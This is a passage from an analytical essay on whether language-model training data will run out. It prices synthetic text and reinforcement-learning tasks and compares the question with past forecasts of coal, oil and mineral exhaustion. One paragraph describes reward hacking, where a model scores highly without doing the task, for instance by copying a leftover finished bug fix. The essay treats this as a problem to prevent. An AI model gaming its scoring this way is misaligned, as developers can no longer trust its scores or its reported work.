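The gap between 0.026 and 0.7 is too wide for random error, and much of it probably comes from what the two groups measured. Kim and colleagues used the loss on ordinary web text, which improves only if the model gets better at everything the web contains. Yu and Xiong used tests of knowledge and reasoning, and their rewriter turned pages into the kind of questions found in such tests. They also compared their method with plain repetition, while Kim and colleagues compared theirs with repetition already tuned to prevent overfitting.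 The rate of 0.026 is a better guide to general knowledge of the web, and 0.7 is a better guide to skills that a developer can target.

### What a replacement costs

Writing synthetic text is cheap. The 486 billion tokens from the 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 14,700 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which at $2 an hour is 6 cents per million tokens. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) counts four operations per parameter of the rewriter for each new token. That gives a lower bound on the cost of about 1 cent per million tokens if the chips ran as efficiently as in training.

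Developers can also pay a service to write the synthetic text. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) quotes a price for an 8-billion-parameter model of 5 cents per million tokens read and 8 cents per million written. At those prices, rewriting a 1,243-token page as a 708-token version, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, costs 17 cents per million new tokens. At the GPT-5.2 prices in *SLS-Bench* (2026), $1.75 and $14, the same rewriting costs $17 per million new tokens, though GPT-5.2 is no longer the newest model.

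Checking synthetic text can cost much more than generating it. For one of its datasets, *Human or Synthetic?* reports spending $16 for an 8-billion-parameter model to write 24 million tokens and $1,053 for a larger model to judge the results, a total of about $45 per million tokens. But these were short answers for a later stage of training, where quality matters more than quantity.

Dividing the cost of writing by the substitution rate gives a first estimate of what it costs to replace a million human tokens:

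| Writer | Cost per million synthetic tokens | Cost per million human tokens replaced, at a rate of 0.7 | At a rate of 0.026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter model on rented chips | $0.06 | $0.09 | $2.30 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, bought as a service | $0.17 | $0.24 | $6.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | $17 | $24 | $660 |

But this leaves out the larger cost, which is training on the extra text. If one human token takes 39 synthetic ones to replace, the developer has to pay for 39 times as much training. Let g be the cost of writing a token, k the cost of training on it and s the substitution rate. The full cost of replacing a human token, beyond what it would have cost to train on the human token itself, is

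b = (g + k)/s − k

For a model with a trillion active parameters, k is about $8 per million tokens. The next table assumes one pass over each synthetic token and writing costs of 17 cents for rephrasing and 23 cents for inserted explanations, which require the rewriter to read more. The last column shows how many times larger than the compute-optimal size for its text a model must be before synthetic data becomes a better use of computing than a still larger model. By the earlier loss formula, this multiple is 1/s³ if writing costs are negligible.

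| Substitute | Substitution rate | Cost of replacing a million human tokens | Model size at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pass over human text | 0.9 | $0.90 | 1.4 times |
| Rephrasing with an adaptive rewriter, judged by tests | 0.7 | $3.70 | 3 times |
| Five or six passes over human text | 0.5 | $8 | 8 times |
| 32 inserted explanations per document, judged by loss | 0.072 | $106 | 2,700 times |
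| 32 rephrased versions per document, judged by loss | 0.026 | $306 | 57,000 times |

The last two rows make sense only if computing is almost free, as Kim and colleagues assumed. A developer on a budget would stop after a few versions of each page, even though each new version would still add a good deal. The thresholds also don't account for overfitting, which makes very large models trained on little text less attractive than the formula implies.

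Even the highest of these costs is less than a tenth of the $3,400 for commissioned typing. So where rephrased text is a good enough substitute, scarcity can't push the price of ordinary text much above $300 per million tokens, and the ceiling may be only a few dollars.

The price ceiling holds only while more rephrasing still helps, so rephrasing is more like enhanced oil recovery than a backstop. If the gains of 1.48 to 1.80 times applied to the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, which already includes repetition, the stock would grow to between 440 and 540 trillion. That would delay full use by seven to seventeen months. Checked problems are closer to a backstop, because a model can keep writing new ones. But they teach mathematics and programming, so they are a poor substitute for text such as a newspaper archive.

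### What collapse would do to the market

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, asks what happens to prices if machine text spreads through the data that developers buy. The theory assumes that human text becomes more productive, and synthetic text less so, as the machine-written share ρ rises. Buyers would then pay an increasing premium for text with a guaranteed human origin. The paper also fits a formula for model quality Q after t generations:

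Q(t) = Q(0) × e^(−0.183tρ²)

Quality falls by 15% over ten generations when the machine share is 30%, and by 77% when it is 90%. The share reaches 78% in a simulated market without rules. It is 41% under the paper's proposed payment scheme, and a subsidy for human text cuts it to 22%.

These figures are weak evidence about real prices. The theory assumes, rather than derives, that human text grows in value. Its formula lowers quality whenever any of the text is synthetic, but Kang and colleagues found that models did best with about 30% rephrased text. The theory also ignores that data is nonrival, since it requires the amounts sold to all developers to add up to the amount supplied. The recommended subsidy shrinks as collapse becomes more harmful, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose.

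The paper's more useful argument is that if only the seller knows whether a person wrote the text, no payment scheme can reliably separate human text from machine text. Original writers face the same problem in Dai and colleagues' theory. A premium for human text should therefore appear first where its origin is easy to prove, as with books and newspapers printed before ChatGPT's release. A forecaster could look for it by comparing what developers pay for a publisher's archive from before November 2022 with what they pay for its later articles, once contracts price the two separately.

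## Price reinforcement learning as a substitute

Most synthetic text still depends on human writing, but *reinforcement learning* (RL) gets its training signal from scores. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. Once somebody has written the task and the scoring rule, the model can train on the task without new human text. RL could therefore be a true backstop if models learn enough from the scores and the tasks are cheap enough.

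### How much a scored attempt can teach

Suppose the task is to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model makes ten attempts. Two pass and score 1, and eight fail and score 0, so the average score is 0.2. A common RL method subtracts this average from each score, which gives each success +0.8 and each failure −0.2. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, without anyone having to show the model a correct repair.

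If all ten attempts pass, the average is 1, so every attempt gets zero and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all ten fail, so the model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or never solves.

Even a well-chosen task teaches little per attempt. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a score is

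H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Text gives a model a training signal at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of capacity for each token it trained on, roughly enough to store everything it could learn from the text. A 500-word page has 625 tokens, or about 1,900 bits at that rate.

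| Success rate | Information per attempt | Attempts needed to match a page of text | Chance that 64 attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0 bits | No number is enough | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 160,000 | 6% |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 13,000 | 73% |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 2,600 | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1,900 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 4,000 | Nearly 100% |

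Attempts are also long. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) puts the average for advanced tasks at about 100,000 tokens. At that length, a model with a 50% success rate has to write 190 million tokens to get as much information as one page contains.

Whole training runs contain little information by this measure. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 5.3 million attempts in the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At one bit each, that is about as much information as 20 novels. To test whether RL needs so little capacity, Thinking Machines froze a model with 8 billion parameters and trained only an add-on with 3 million. On mathematics problems, RL with the add-on worked as well as RL on the full model.

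Twenty more novels would not have taught DeepSeek's model to solve competition problems, so for some purposes a bit from RL must be worth far more than a bit from text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is because most of what a model learns from predicting text has nothing to do with any particular task, while an RL score concerns only success at that task. The essay's best evidence is that a model improves less by learning to predict its own successful attempts token by token than by training on their scores. Prediction extracts many more bits from the same attempts, so the advantage of RL must come from what it rewards.

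The essay is openly speculative, but it also explains why RL has limits. A few well-aimed bits of information can adjust a model that is already close to succeeding, but they can't teach it English.

### Tasks run out too

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build RL environments. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. A given model can learn efficiently only from tasks with success rates between those limits.

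Suppose each round of training doubles a model's odds of success on a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A task that starts at a 2% success rate then passes 70% after seven rounds, so the model can use it up quickly. Some tasks that were impossible at first also become possible, because the model has learned related skills from easier ones. Developers therefore want a set of tasks whose difficulty increases gradually.

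In mining terms, the tasks in the useful range are the reserve. The reserve gains hard tasks and loses easy ones as the model improves. Unlike ore, which runs out only through mining, a task can become worthless to a developer that has never used it, if the developer's next model can already solve it. Other developers can still train weaker models on the same task, so tasks are nonrival, like text.

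Developers used the cheap tasks first. Depue says that early RL on reasoning used mathematics and coding problems that were already online, and warns that developers are "quickly running dry of hard tasks". Experts now make a large share of the hard tasks to order.

### What a task costs

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies that sell RL environments. Some build copies of websites where a model can practise ordering food or booking a room. Others supply broken programs to repair, or office work in simulated business software. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for coding tasks, and *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* ("SemiAnalysis's latest discussion"), by 许超, adds a figure for the best of them.

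| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Typical task, early 2026 | $200–2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Decent coding task, July 2026 | Over $5,000 | Kan and colleagues |
| Best coding tasks, July 2026 | Over $10,000 | 许超 |

One copy of a website can serve hundreds of tasks. If 200 tasks share a copy, a $20,000 one adds $100 to the cost of each task, and the $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. The rows for tasks don't show how fast prices rose in 2026, because the first row covers all kinds of work and the other two cover only programming.

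Most of the price of a coding task is labour. According to Kan and colleagues, the start-up Mechanize pays its software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects each of them to produce one good task a week. That is about $8,000 in salary per task. Good tasks are hard to produce because a leading model must fail at them most of the time but not always, and the only way to check this is to let the model try.

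Trying is expensive. Erdil and colleagues expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At the $15 per million tokens that customers then paid for the model Grok 4, one attempt costs $7.50, and 128 attempts to measure a task's difficulty cost $960. A training run with 64 attempts at the task costs:

500,000 tokens × 64 × $15 per million = $480

If the developer reuses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argued that nobody would waste that much computing on a $100 task, and predicted in August 2025 that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They were right about coding tasks. They work at Mechanize, so they had an interest in high prices.

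The $2,400 is what customers would pay for the computing, which is more than it costs the developer. 许超 reports an estimate that Anthropic keeps at least 85% of what customers pay for direct access to its models. At that margin, the computing costs at most $360. But a developer that is short of chips gives up $2,400 in sales to train on the task, so its cost is then $2,400.

The remaining cost is preventing *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the finished repair in a later version of the program that the supplier forgot to remove. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and cheats in another 1%. Cheating then makes up a third of the attempts that training reinforces, and it will spread if it is easier to learn than the honest solution. Because a bad scoring rule trains the model to exploit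 it, it can do more harm than bad synthetic text, which only dilutes a training set. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to cheating as their top requirement, and one said that it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

A developer could buy and scan about 740 used novels for $7,400, the price of a $5,000 RL task plus its computing. Developers who choose the task evidently expect more from it than from the novels. But this comparison doesn't give a substitution rate for RL, because the task and the novels improve different skills.

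### Budgets, revenues and rents

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments within a year. Its actual spending at the time was probably far lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and forecasts that developers' spending will grow three- to fivefold in 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending started at $90 million and grew fivefold, it would reach $450 million, less than half of the reported $1 billion.

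Estimates for the whole industry are no firmer. 许超 relays a SemiAnalysis forecast that developers' budgets for RL data will total more than $10 billion in 2026. The revenues that suppliers have disclosed or leaked are smaller. In mid-2026, annualized revenue was $2 billion at Mercor, $1 billion or more each at Surge and Handshake, and around $100 million each at three newer companies, including Mechanize. The total is at least $4.3 billion, some of which pays for other kinds of data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* puts the six largest Chinese developers' spending with American data companies at about $500 million a year, but nobody has a separate figure for RL environments.

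Developers' own teams may account for part of the gap. Meta moved about 3,000 engineers to full-time work making tasks and environments in 2026, according to Kan and colleagues. If those engineers work as fast as Mechanize expects its own to, they will make about 150,000 tasks a year.

Mercor's accounts give the best evidence of whether scarce tasks earn a rent. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's sales at an annual rate of $3 billion in October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work, and its gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned 4.16 billion yuan in six months, more than in all of last year") (茄子, 2026).

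Any scarcity rent Mercor earns is therefore at most a third of the price, and that third also has to cover its staff and software. Experts may also earn a rent, since some of the best contractors make over $1 million a year. Mercor expects its margin to reach 56% by 2030, partly because it plans to sell more to ordinary companies. If the margin on sales to AI developers rose that far despite competition from dozens of suppliers, a forecaster could take it as a sign that good tasks had become scarce.

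Suppliers charge four to five times as much for a task that only one developer may use, according to Barber and Denain. *The Verge*'s *Feeding the machine* reports that about five companies account for most spending on training data. So the premium for exclusivity is roughly what a supplier would lose by not selling the same task to the other companies, as expected for a nonrival good.

### How far the gains go

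Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to measure how performance grows with RL. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

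R₀ is the success rate before RL, and R(C) is the rate after an amount of computing C. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With the best method, the ceiling for an 8-billion-parameter model was 61% and B was about 2. If the model starts at 20%, it reaches about 41% at C_mid, 53% with twice as much computing, 59% with four times as much and 60% with eight times as much. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the rest.

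The ceiling is specific to one model, one method and one set of tasks. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and longer attempts also raised it. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. The smaller model also trained repeatedly on the same problems, so new tasks might have improved it further. Khatri and colleagues leave the effect of more tasks to later research, but forecasters need to know that effect to work out how much another task is worth.

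Computing sets a separate limit. The RL stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computing as its pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL would raise the total computing for training by about a third. A second tenfold increase would multiply the new total by about three and a half. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its RL computing more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3, so the stage when RL could grow tenfold with a relatively small effect on the total may already be over.

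### Does practice transfer?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, argue for RL in general in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They say that human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that AI systems will learn mostly from their own experience. Their main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through RL with a proof checker.

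Stronger evidence has since come from mathematics, where models proved several famous open conjectures in 2026. But it is unclear how much RL contributed. Depue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics to custom RL tasks and carefully collected text for the training stage just before RL. A reader of his essay adds that progress on the unit-distance problem, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, drew on a large digitised literature. Biologists have no comparable record of what happens inside a cell.

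Experimental results conflict on whether RL teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given a few hundred attempts at each. This can happen if RL concentrates a model on its most successful approach. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but it may never solve the problem if training removes the approach that occasionally worked.

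*ProRL*, another 2025 study, found the opposite after much longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, its 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 16,000 hours of chip time on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies that the original model lacked. Short RL runs may therefore mostly sharpen abilities gained in pretraining, while long and varied runs can add new ones. The models in both studies were small by current standards.

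Even a real improvement may stay within one field. Khatri and colleagues' models also improved on a mathematics competition outside their training collection, but some runs with small batches stopped improving there while their scores on problems like those in training kept rising. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, first with RL and separately by having it imitate written solutions. The gains from RL carried over to other fields, whereas imitation often damaged general skills. RL may therefore transfer better than imitation, though one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

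Work that no program can score is the harder case. For most office work, a person or another model scores the result with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Tasks with rubrics can also be unrealistic. Kan and colleagues cite a request for a travel itinerary in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The request is over 1,000 words long and lists every detail, but in a real office the hard part would be finding those details in emails and messages. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, reports dramatic gains from a legal environment built with lawyers. However, Mercor sells such environments, and the gains were on tasks from the same field.

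### Where the scarcity goes

RL is a poor way to learn facts. Suppose a model has to learn a ten-digit telephone number that appears nowhere in its training text. If it guesses at random, it needs ten billion attempts on average to get the number right once. At 100 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, that costs $15 million, while one line of text could teach it the number for almost nothing. RL can instead teach the model to look the number up, provided someone has written it down.

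Better pretraining also makes RL more productive. If more or better text raises a model's success rate on a set of tasks from 0.1% to 2%, each attempt provides 12 times as much information. The model then learns far more from the same RL budget, so RL increases the value of text that brings new tasks within reach. RL and text are therefore complements for most kinds of work. RL comes closest to replacing text in mathematics and programming, where pretrained models are already close to success and a program can check the answer.

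Elsewhere, the scarce resource becomes people who know how the work is done. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that an AI system needs to know both how people do a task in general and how a particular company does it, and that models know neither by default. Companies that make tasks are now looking for recordings of people at work. Kan and colleagues explain that a model can draft a good rubric from several thousand recordings of people doing roughly the same job, and a person then checks the draft. Meta has begun recording its own employees' screens and keystrokes. Such recordings are new human data, even though they contain little prose.

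The supply of expert tasks has no fixed limit. Mercor's contractors worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. If a good task takes 40 hours, that is enough for about 63,000 tasks, and higher pay would attract more people. Mercor also bought Deeptune, a company that had recreated hundreds of business applications for models to practise in. Expert tasks are closer to a renewable resource with a rising cost than to a stock that runs out, and they need constant replacement because working methods change. Good coding tasks in mid-2026 involved directing several AI assistants at once, which hardly any programmer had done seven months earlier.

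The cost of a task rises as models improve because fewer people can write a suitable one. An expert who earns $1 million a year and writes one good task a week costs $20,000 per task, which is already the price of the most complex coding tasks, though these are rare. That cost would fall sharply if models could write reliable tasks for their successors. Erdil and colleagues doubt that automatically generated tasks can match those written by experts, because they are less varied and models learn less from them. A forecaster should allow for Erdil and colleagues being wrong in fields where a program can check the answer.

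## Check the forecast against earlier predictions of exhaustion

The dates for full use of human text, between late 2028 and early 2032, come from comparing growing demand with a fixed stock. People have forecast the end of coal, oil and metals in much the same way since the 1860s. Some got the date nearly right but misjudged what would happen next.

### British coal, 1865

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons began with the estimate that Britain's coal would last 1,100 years at the current rate of use. But use was growing by about 3.5% a year. If a stock would last S years at constant use, and use grows at a rate g, the stock lasts

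T = ln(1 + gS)/g

years. With S = 1,100 and g = 0.035, that is 105 years. Jevons expected trouble sooner, because deeper mines would cost more to work. He thought that output would be in retreat within a hundred years at most, and perhaps within one or two generations, according to Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011).

British coal output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, 48 years after Jevons's book, according to Our World in Data. It had grown by about 2.4% a year from 93 million tons in 1865. At Jevons's rate of 3.5%, it would have reached about 485 million by 1913.

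British coal output stayed fairly high for decades after its 1913 peak and fell quickly only from 1960, as Britain switched to other fuels. Exhausted mines had little to do with the decline. The last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024 (Carbon Brief, *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low*), and mines produced 120,000 tonnes in 2025, or 0.04% of the 1913 peak. *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2*, part of the British government's energy statistics from DESNZ, attributes the recent contraction to lower demand. Jevons was right that coal would peak, but he did not foresee the substitutes that would make the peak fairly harmless.

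### American oil, 1956

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, based his forecast of US oil production on two facts about any finite resource. Production must start and end at zero, and the area under the production curve can't exceed the amount in the ground. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels in total. He drew a bell-shaped curve with that area by hand, and it peaked in about 1965. When he assumed a total of 200 billion barrels, the peak moved to about 1970.

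He later used a formula, the logistic curve, which gives similar dates:

P = aQ(1 − Q/Q∞)

P is yearly production, Q is everything produced so far, Q∞ is the eventual total, and a is a growth rate. Production peaks when half the eventual total has been produced. By the end of 1955, the United States had produced about 53 billion barrels and was adding 2.42 billion a year. An eventual total of 150 billion barrels implies a peak in 1964, and 200 billion implies one in 1972.

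Production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and then fell for 38 years to 1.8 billion. But new techniques let companies extract oil from shale, and production passed the old record in 2018. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, considers the theory refuted and flawed from the start. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* calls the same forecasts "prescient". Hubbert's 1956 forecast would have guided an oil company well for half a century, though he was wrong to rule out a second, higher peak.

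Hubbert's 1970 date was also partly lucky, because his estimate of the stock was too low. American wells had produced 239 billion barrels by 2021, well above his upper figure, and they were still producing. Putting 239 billion into the formula would have given a peak in 1977.

Hubbert's own paper included evidence that production can peak more than once. Oil production in Illinois peaked soon after 1905, when prospectors had only surface rocks to go by. It peaked again in 1940, about four times as high, after they began using seismographs. Hubbert acknowledged that production could pass through "one or several maxima", but he drew the national curve with only one.

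### *The Limits to Growth*, 1972

*The Limits to Growth*, a study sponsored by the Club of Rome, used a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and resources. It warned that if trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, probably in a sudden collapse. That deadline is still decades away, but a 1992 update by the same team gave earlier dates. In its basic scenario, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. Actual food production per person has kept rising.

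*Hotelling's Rule Repealed?* (Schmidt, 1988) explains that the original projections left out how prices respond. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it and producers look for more. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) found that the equations kept the relationship between output and resource use the same over time. The team had lowered resource use for a given level of output once, in 1992, to match savings that industry had already made, and then assumed no further savings.

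Nordhaus's alternative starts from the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily an economy can replace one input with another. In his figures, natural resources account for about a tenth of the value of output. If the elasticity is 1, that share stays constant, and halving the supply of resources cuts output by only 7%, because 0.5^0.1 is 0.93. If the elasticity is lower, the share of the scarcest input rises towards 100%, and that input eventually limits total output unless technology improves.

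For language models, the loss formula gives this elasticity. With both exponents at one third, the elasticity between model size and text is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. Because that is below 1, larger models can't make up for missing text indefinitely, and *The Limits to Growth* fits this case better. Overcoming the shortage would require better methods or other kinds of data.

### A century of prices and a ten-year bet

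In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse tracked the relative prices and extraction costs of natural resources in the United States from 1870 to 1957. Prices swung widely but showed no upward trend except in forestry, according to *Depletable Resources*, an annotated reading list from Stanford. Forestry can be an exception even though trees grow back, because old-growth forest is effectively nonrenewable and nobody can speed up its growth the way an engineer can improve a mine.

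Meanwhile, the known stock of most minerals grew. Proven oil reserves rose from 104 billion barrels in 1950 to 1,002 billion in 1990, even though the world kept burning oil. Chromium reserves grew sixfold and copper and nickel reserves about 3.5-fold, while tin reserves fell by 30%.

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust resources, and two colleagues picked those four metals and tungsten, $200 worth of each. The economist Julian Simon bet that the total would be worth less in ten years, after inflation. It fell from $1,000 to $424, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07.

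The price of tin fell by more than half, although tin was the only one of the four metals whose reserves had shrunk. The cartel that had been holding the price up collapsed in 1985. The starting date also helped Simon, because metal prices had climbed in the late 1970s and, as Schmidt describes for copper, had set off a burst of exploration. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) replayed the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Prices could still have been flat over the century if they climbed slowly in most decades and crashed in a few.

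Ten years is too short for such a test. If prices swing as much as assumed earlier for metals and fuels, ten years of data can be used to estimate the average yearly change only to within about 12 percentage points either way. Licence fees for text have an even shorter history, so a few years of rising or falling fees would not settle whether text is becoming scarcer.

### Where depletion did bite

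The cod off Newfoundland supported fishing for almost five centuries. Factory trawlers then raised the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In the 1980s, boats with good equipment could still find the dense shoals that remained, so catches stayed high and officials overestimated the stock. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, which put some 30,000 people out of work. It did not reopen commercially until 2024, on a small scale.

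Better technology helped prove the oil forecast's critics right, but it also depleted the cod. This was partly because fish caught young leave no offspring, and partly because nobody owned the cod. An oil company can profit from a new field it finds, whereas a captain who spares a shoal leaves it for the next boat. Nordhaus similarly thinks that technology and markets can cope with scarcity in resources that someone can own, but he expects real limits where ownership isn't possible, as with pollution.

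Famous forecasts are also a biased sample, because wrong predictions of exhaustion make better stories than correct ones. Some predictions turn out wrong because people respond to them and prevent the shortage. Nordhaus, who had criticised *The Limits to Growth* for two decades, warned that earlier false cries of "wolf" do not mean "that the woods are safe".

The sample also leaves out resources whose exhaustion hardly mattered. Aluminium makers once depended on cryolite, a mineral with only one large deposit, at Ivittuut in Greenland. Miners had exhausted the deposit by 1987, but factories were already making synthetic cryolite, so aluminium production continued. This is the best precedent for using up a resource without slowing the industry that depends on it.

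### Does the history of oil apply to data?

Ferguson and Levin (2024), in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, use the history of oil to argue that AI will not run out of data. Before 1973, oil was cheap and companies pumped only deposits that were easy to reach. High prices later made deep drilling and shale profitable. They say AI developers are likewise running out only of cheap data. As models become capable of valuable work, developers will pay for paper archives, company databases and data nobody records yet, such as a surgeon's hand movements.

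Their prediction that developers would move to expensive data has held up well, as the growth of Mercor and the market for RL tasks shows. The wider claim depends on whether the causes that kept oil and other minerals from running out also exist for data.

| Why past forecasts were too pessimistic | Example | Counterpart in data |
|---|---|---|
| New deposits | Estimates of Middle Eastern oil rose from 155 to 375 billion barrels in under a decade | Weak: closed archives may open, but nobody will discover a second web |
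| Better extraction | Shale oil | Strong so far: filtering, repetition and rephrasing |
| Substitution | Oil and gas for coal, fibre optics for copper | Strong in mathematics and programming, partial elsewhere |
| Slower demand | British coal grew by 2.4% a year instead of 3.5% | Probably under way: training sets seem to have grown 1.5- to 1.9-fold a year since 2024, instead of 2.4-fold |

The analogy is weakest for new deposits. Ferguson and Levin stress that most printed material has never been digitised, and that search engines can't reach 96 to 99.8% of online data. But Google counted about 130 million distinct books in 2010. At 100,000 tokens each, they hold 13 trillion tokens, less than Llama 3's training set. With the usual allowance for repetition, adding them all would delay full use by two to four months, though they might be more useful per token than web pages. The hidden share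 of the web's text is also smaller than those percentages suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web holds about six times as much text as the indexed part, and that the rest is mostly on closed platforms or in private messages. Ferguson and Levin call such data "proven reserves", but few private messages would qualify as reserves in the mining sense.

Higher prices also increase the supply of text less than they increased the supply of oil, because most licence fees never reach the people who write it. Prices can raise supply as much as they did for oil only where developers commission the data, as when they pay experts to produce it.

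The largest difference is how fast demand grows. Hubbert found that world oil production grew by about 7% a year in its growth phase. At that rate, demand takes 34 years to grow tenfold, which gives explorers and engineers a generation to find more. Demand for text grows tenfold in 2.6 years at 2.4-fold a year, and in less than six years even at 1.5-fold.

### Forecasts of data exhaustion so far

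Forecasts about training data also have a track record, though a short one. In their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that there was too little good text to train a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. A model of that size would need about 2.2 trillion tokens. By April 2024, Meta had trained Llama 3 on nearly seven times that many.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, by counting books, scientific papers, news, code and selected web pages. It gave median dates of early to mid-2024 for when training sets would reach that size, and the later of its two 90% intervals ended in late 2025.

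Taken literally, this forecast was right. Two disclosed training sets, of 12 and 15 trillion tokens, passed 11 trillion in early 2024. But developers had not used up the good text, because careful filtering had turned much of the ordinary web into good text. Like Hubbert, Villalobos and colleagues correctly predicted when use would reach their estimate of the stock, but that estimate was too low.

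In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the stock from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion and moved the median exhaustion date to 2028. They attribute a fivefold increase to filtered web text and a further two- to fivefold increase to repetition. Together these explain a 10- to 25-fold rise, and other changes in method presumably account for the rest.

Oil reserves took 40 years to grow tenfold, while the estimate for text grew 30-fold in 19 months. Yet the date moved by only about four years, which is what the formula for full use predicts:

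ln 30 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

If demand had grown by 7% a year, the same revision would have bought about 50 years.

Another revision of that size seems very unlikely. The current estimate includes the roughly 20% of the indexed web that remains after filtering, so better filtering could enlarge it at most fivefold. Another 30-fold increase, with the same gain from repetition, would require practically all the text on the web, including every private message. Estimates of oil reserves had far more room to grow because explorers had searched only part of the earth's crust. Synthetic data and RL could still postpone a shortage by more than this, but they are substitutes for human data and don't belong in the estimate of the stock.

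Villalobos and colleagues had listed most of these possibilities in 2022, including automatic ways to find good text in poor sources, but left them out of the calculation. Their intervals therefore covered the uncertainty in the numbers but not the chance that the definition of good text would change. They were more cautious in a separate forecast of a slowdown, where their team, when polled, gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

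### Rules for adjusting a forecast

1. *Forecast full use and a slowdown separately.* Coal, cryolite and the 2022 text forecast all support this rule, and it is the most reliable of the six. A date for the first event says little about the second without an estimate of what substitutes cost.

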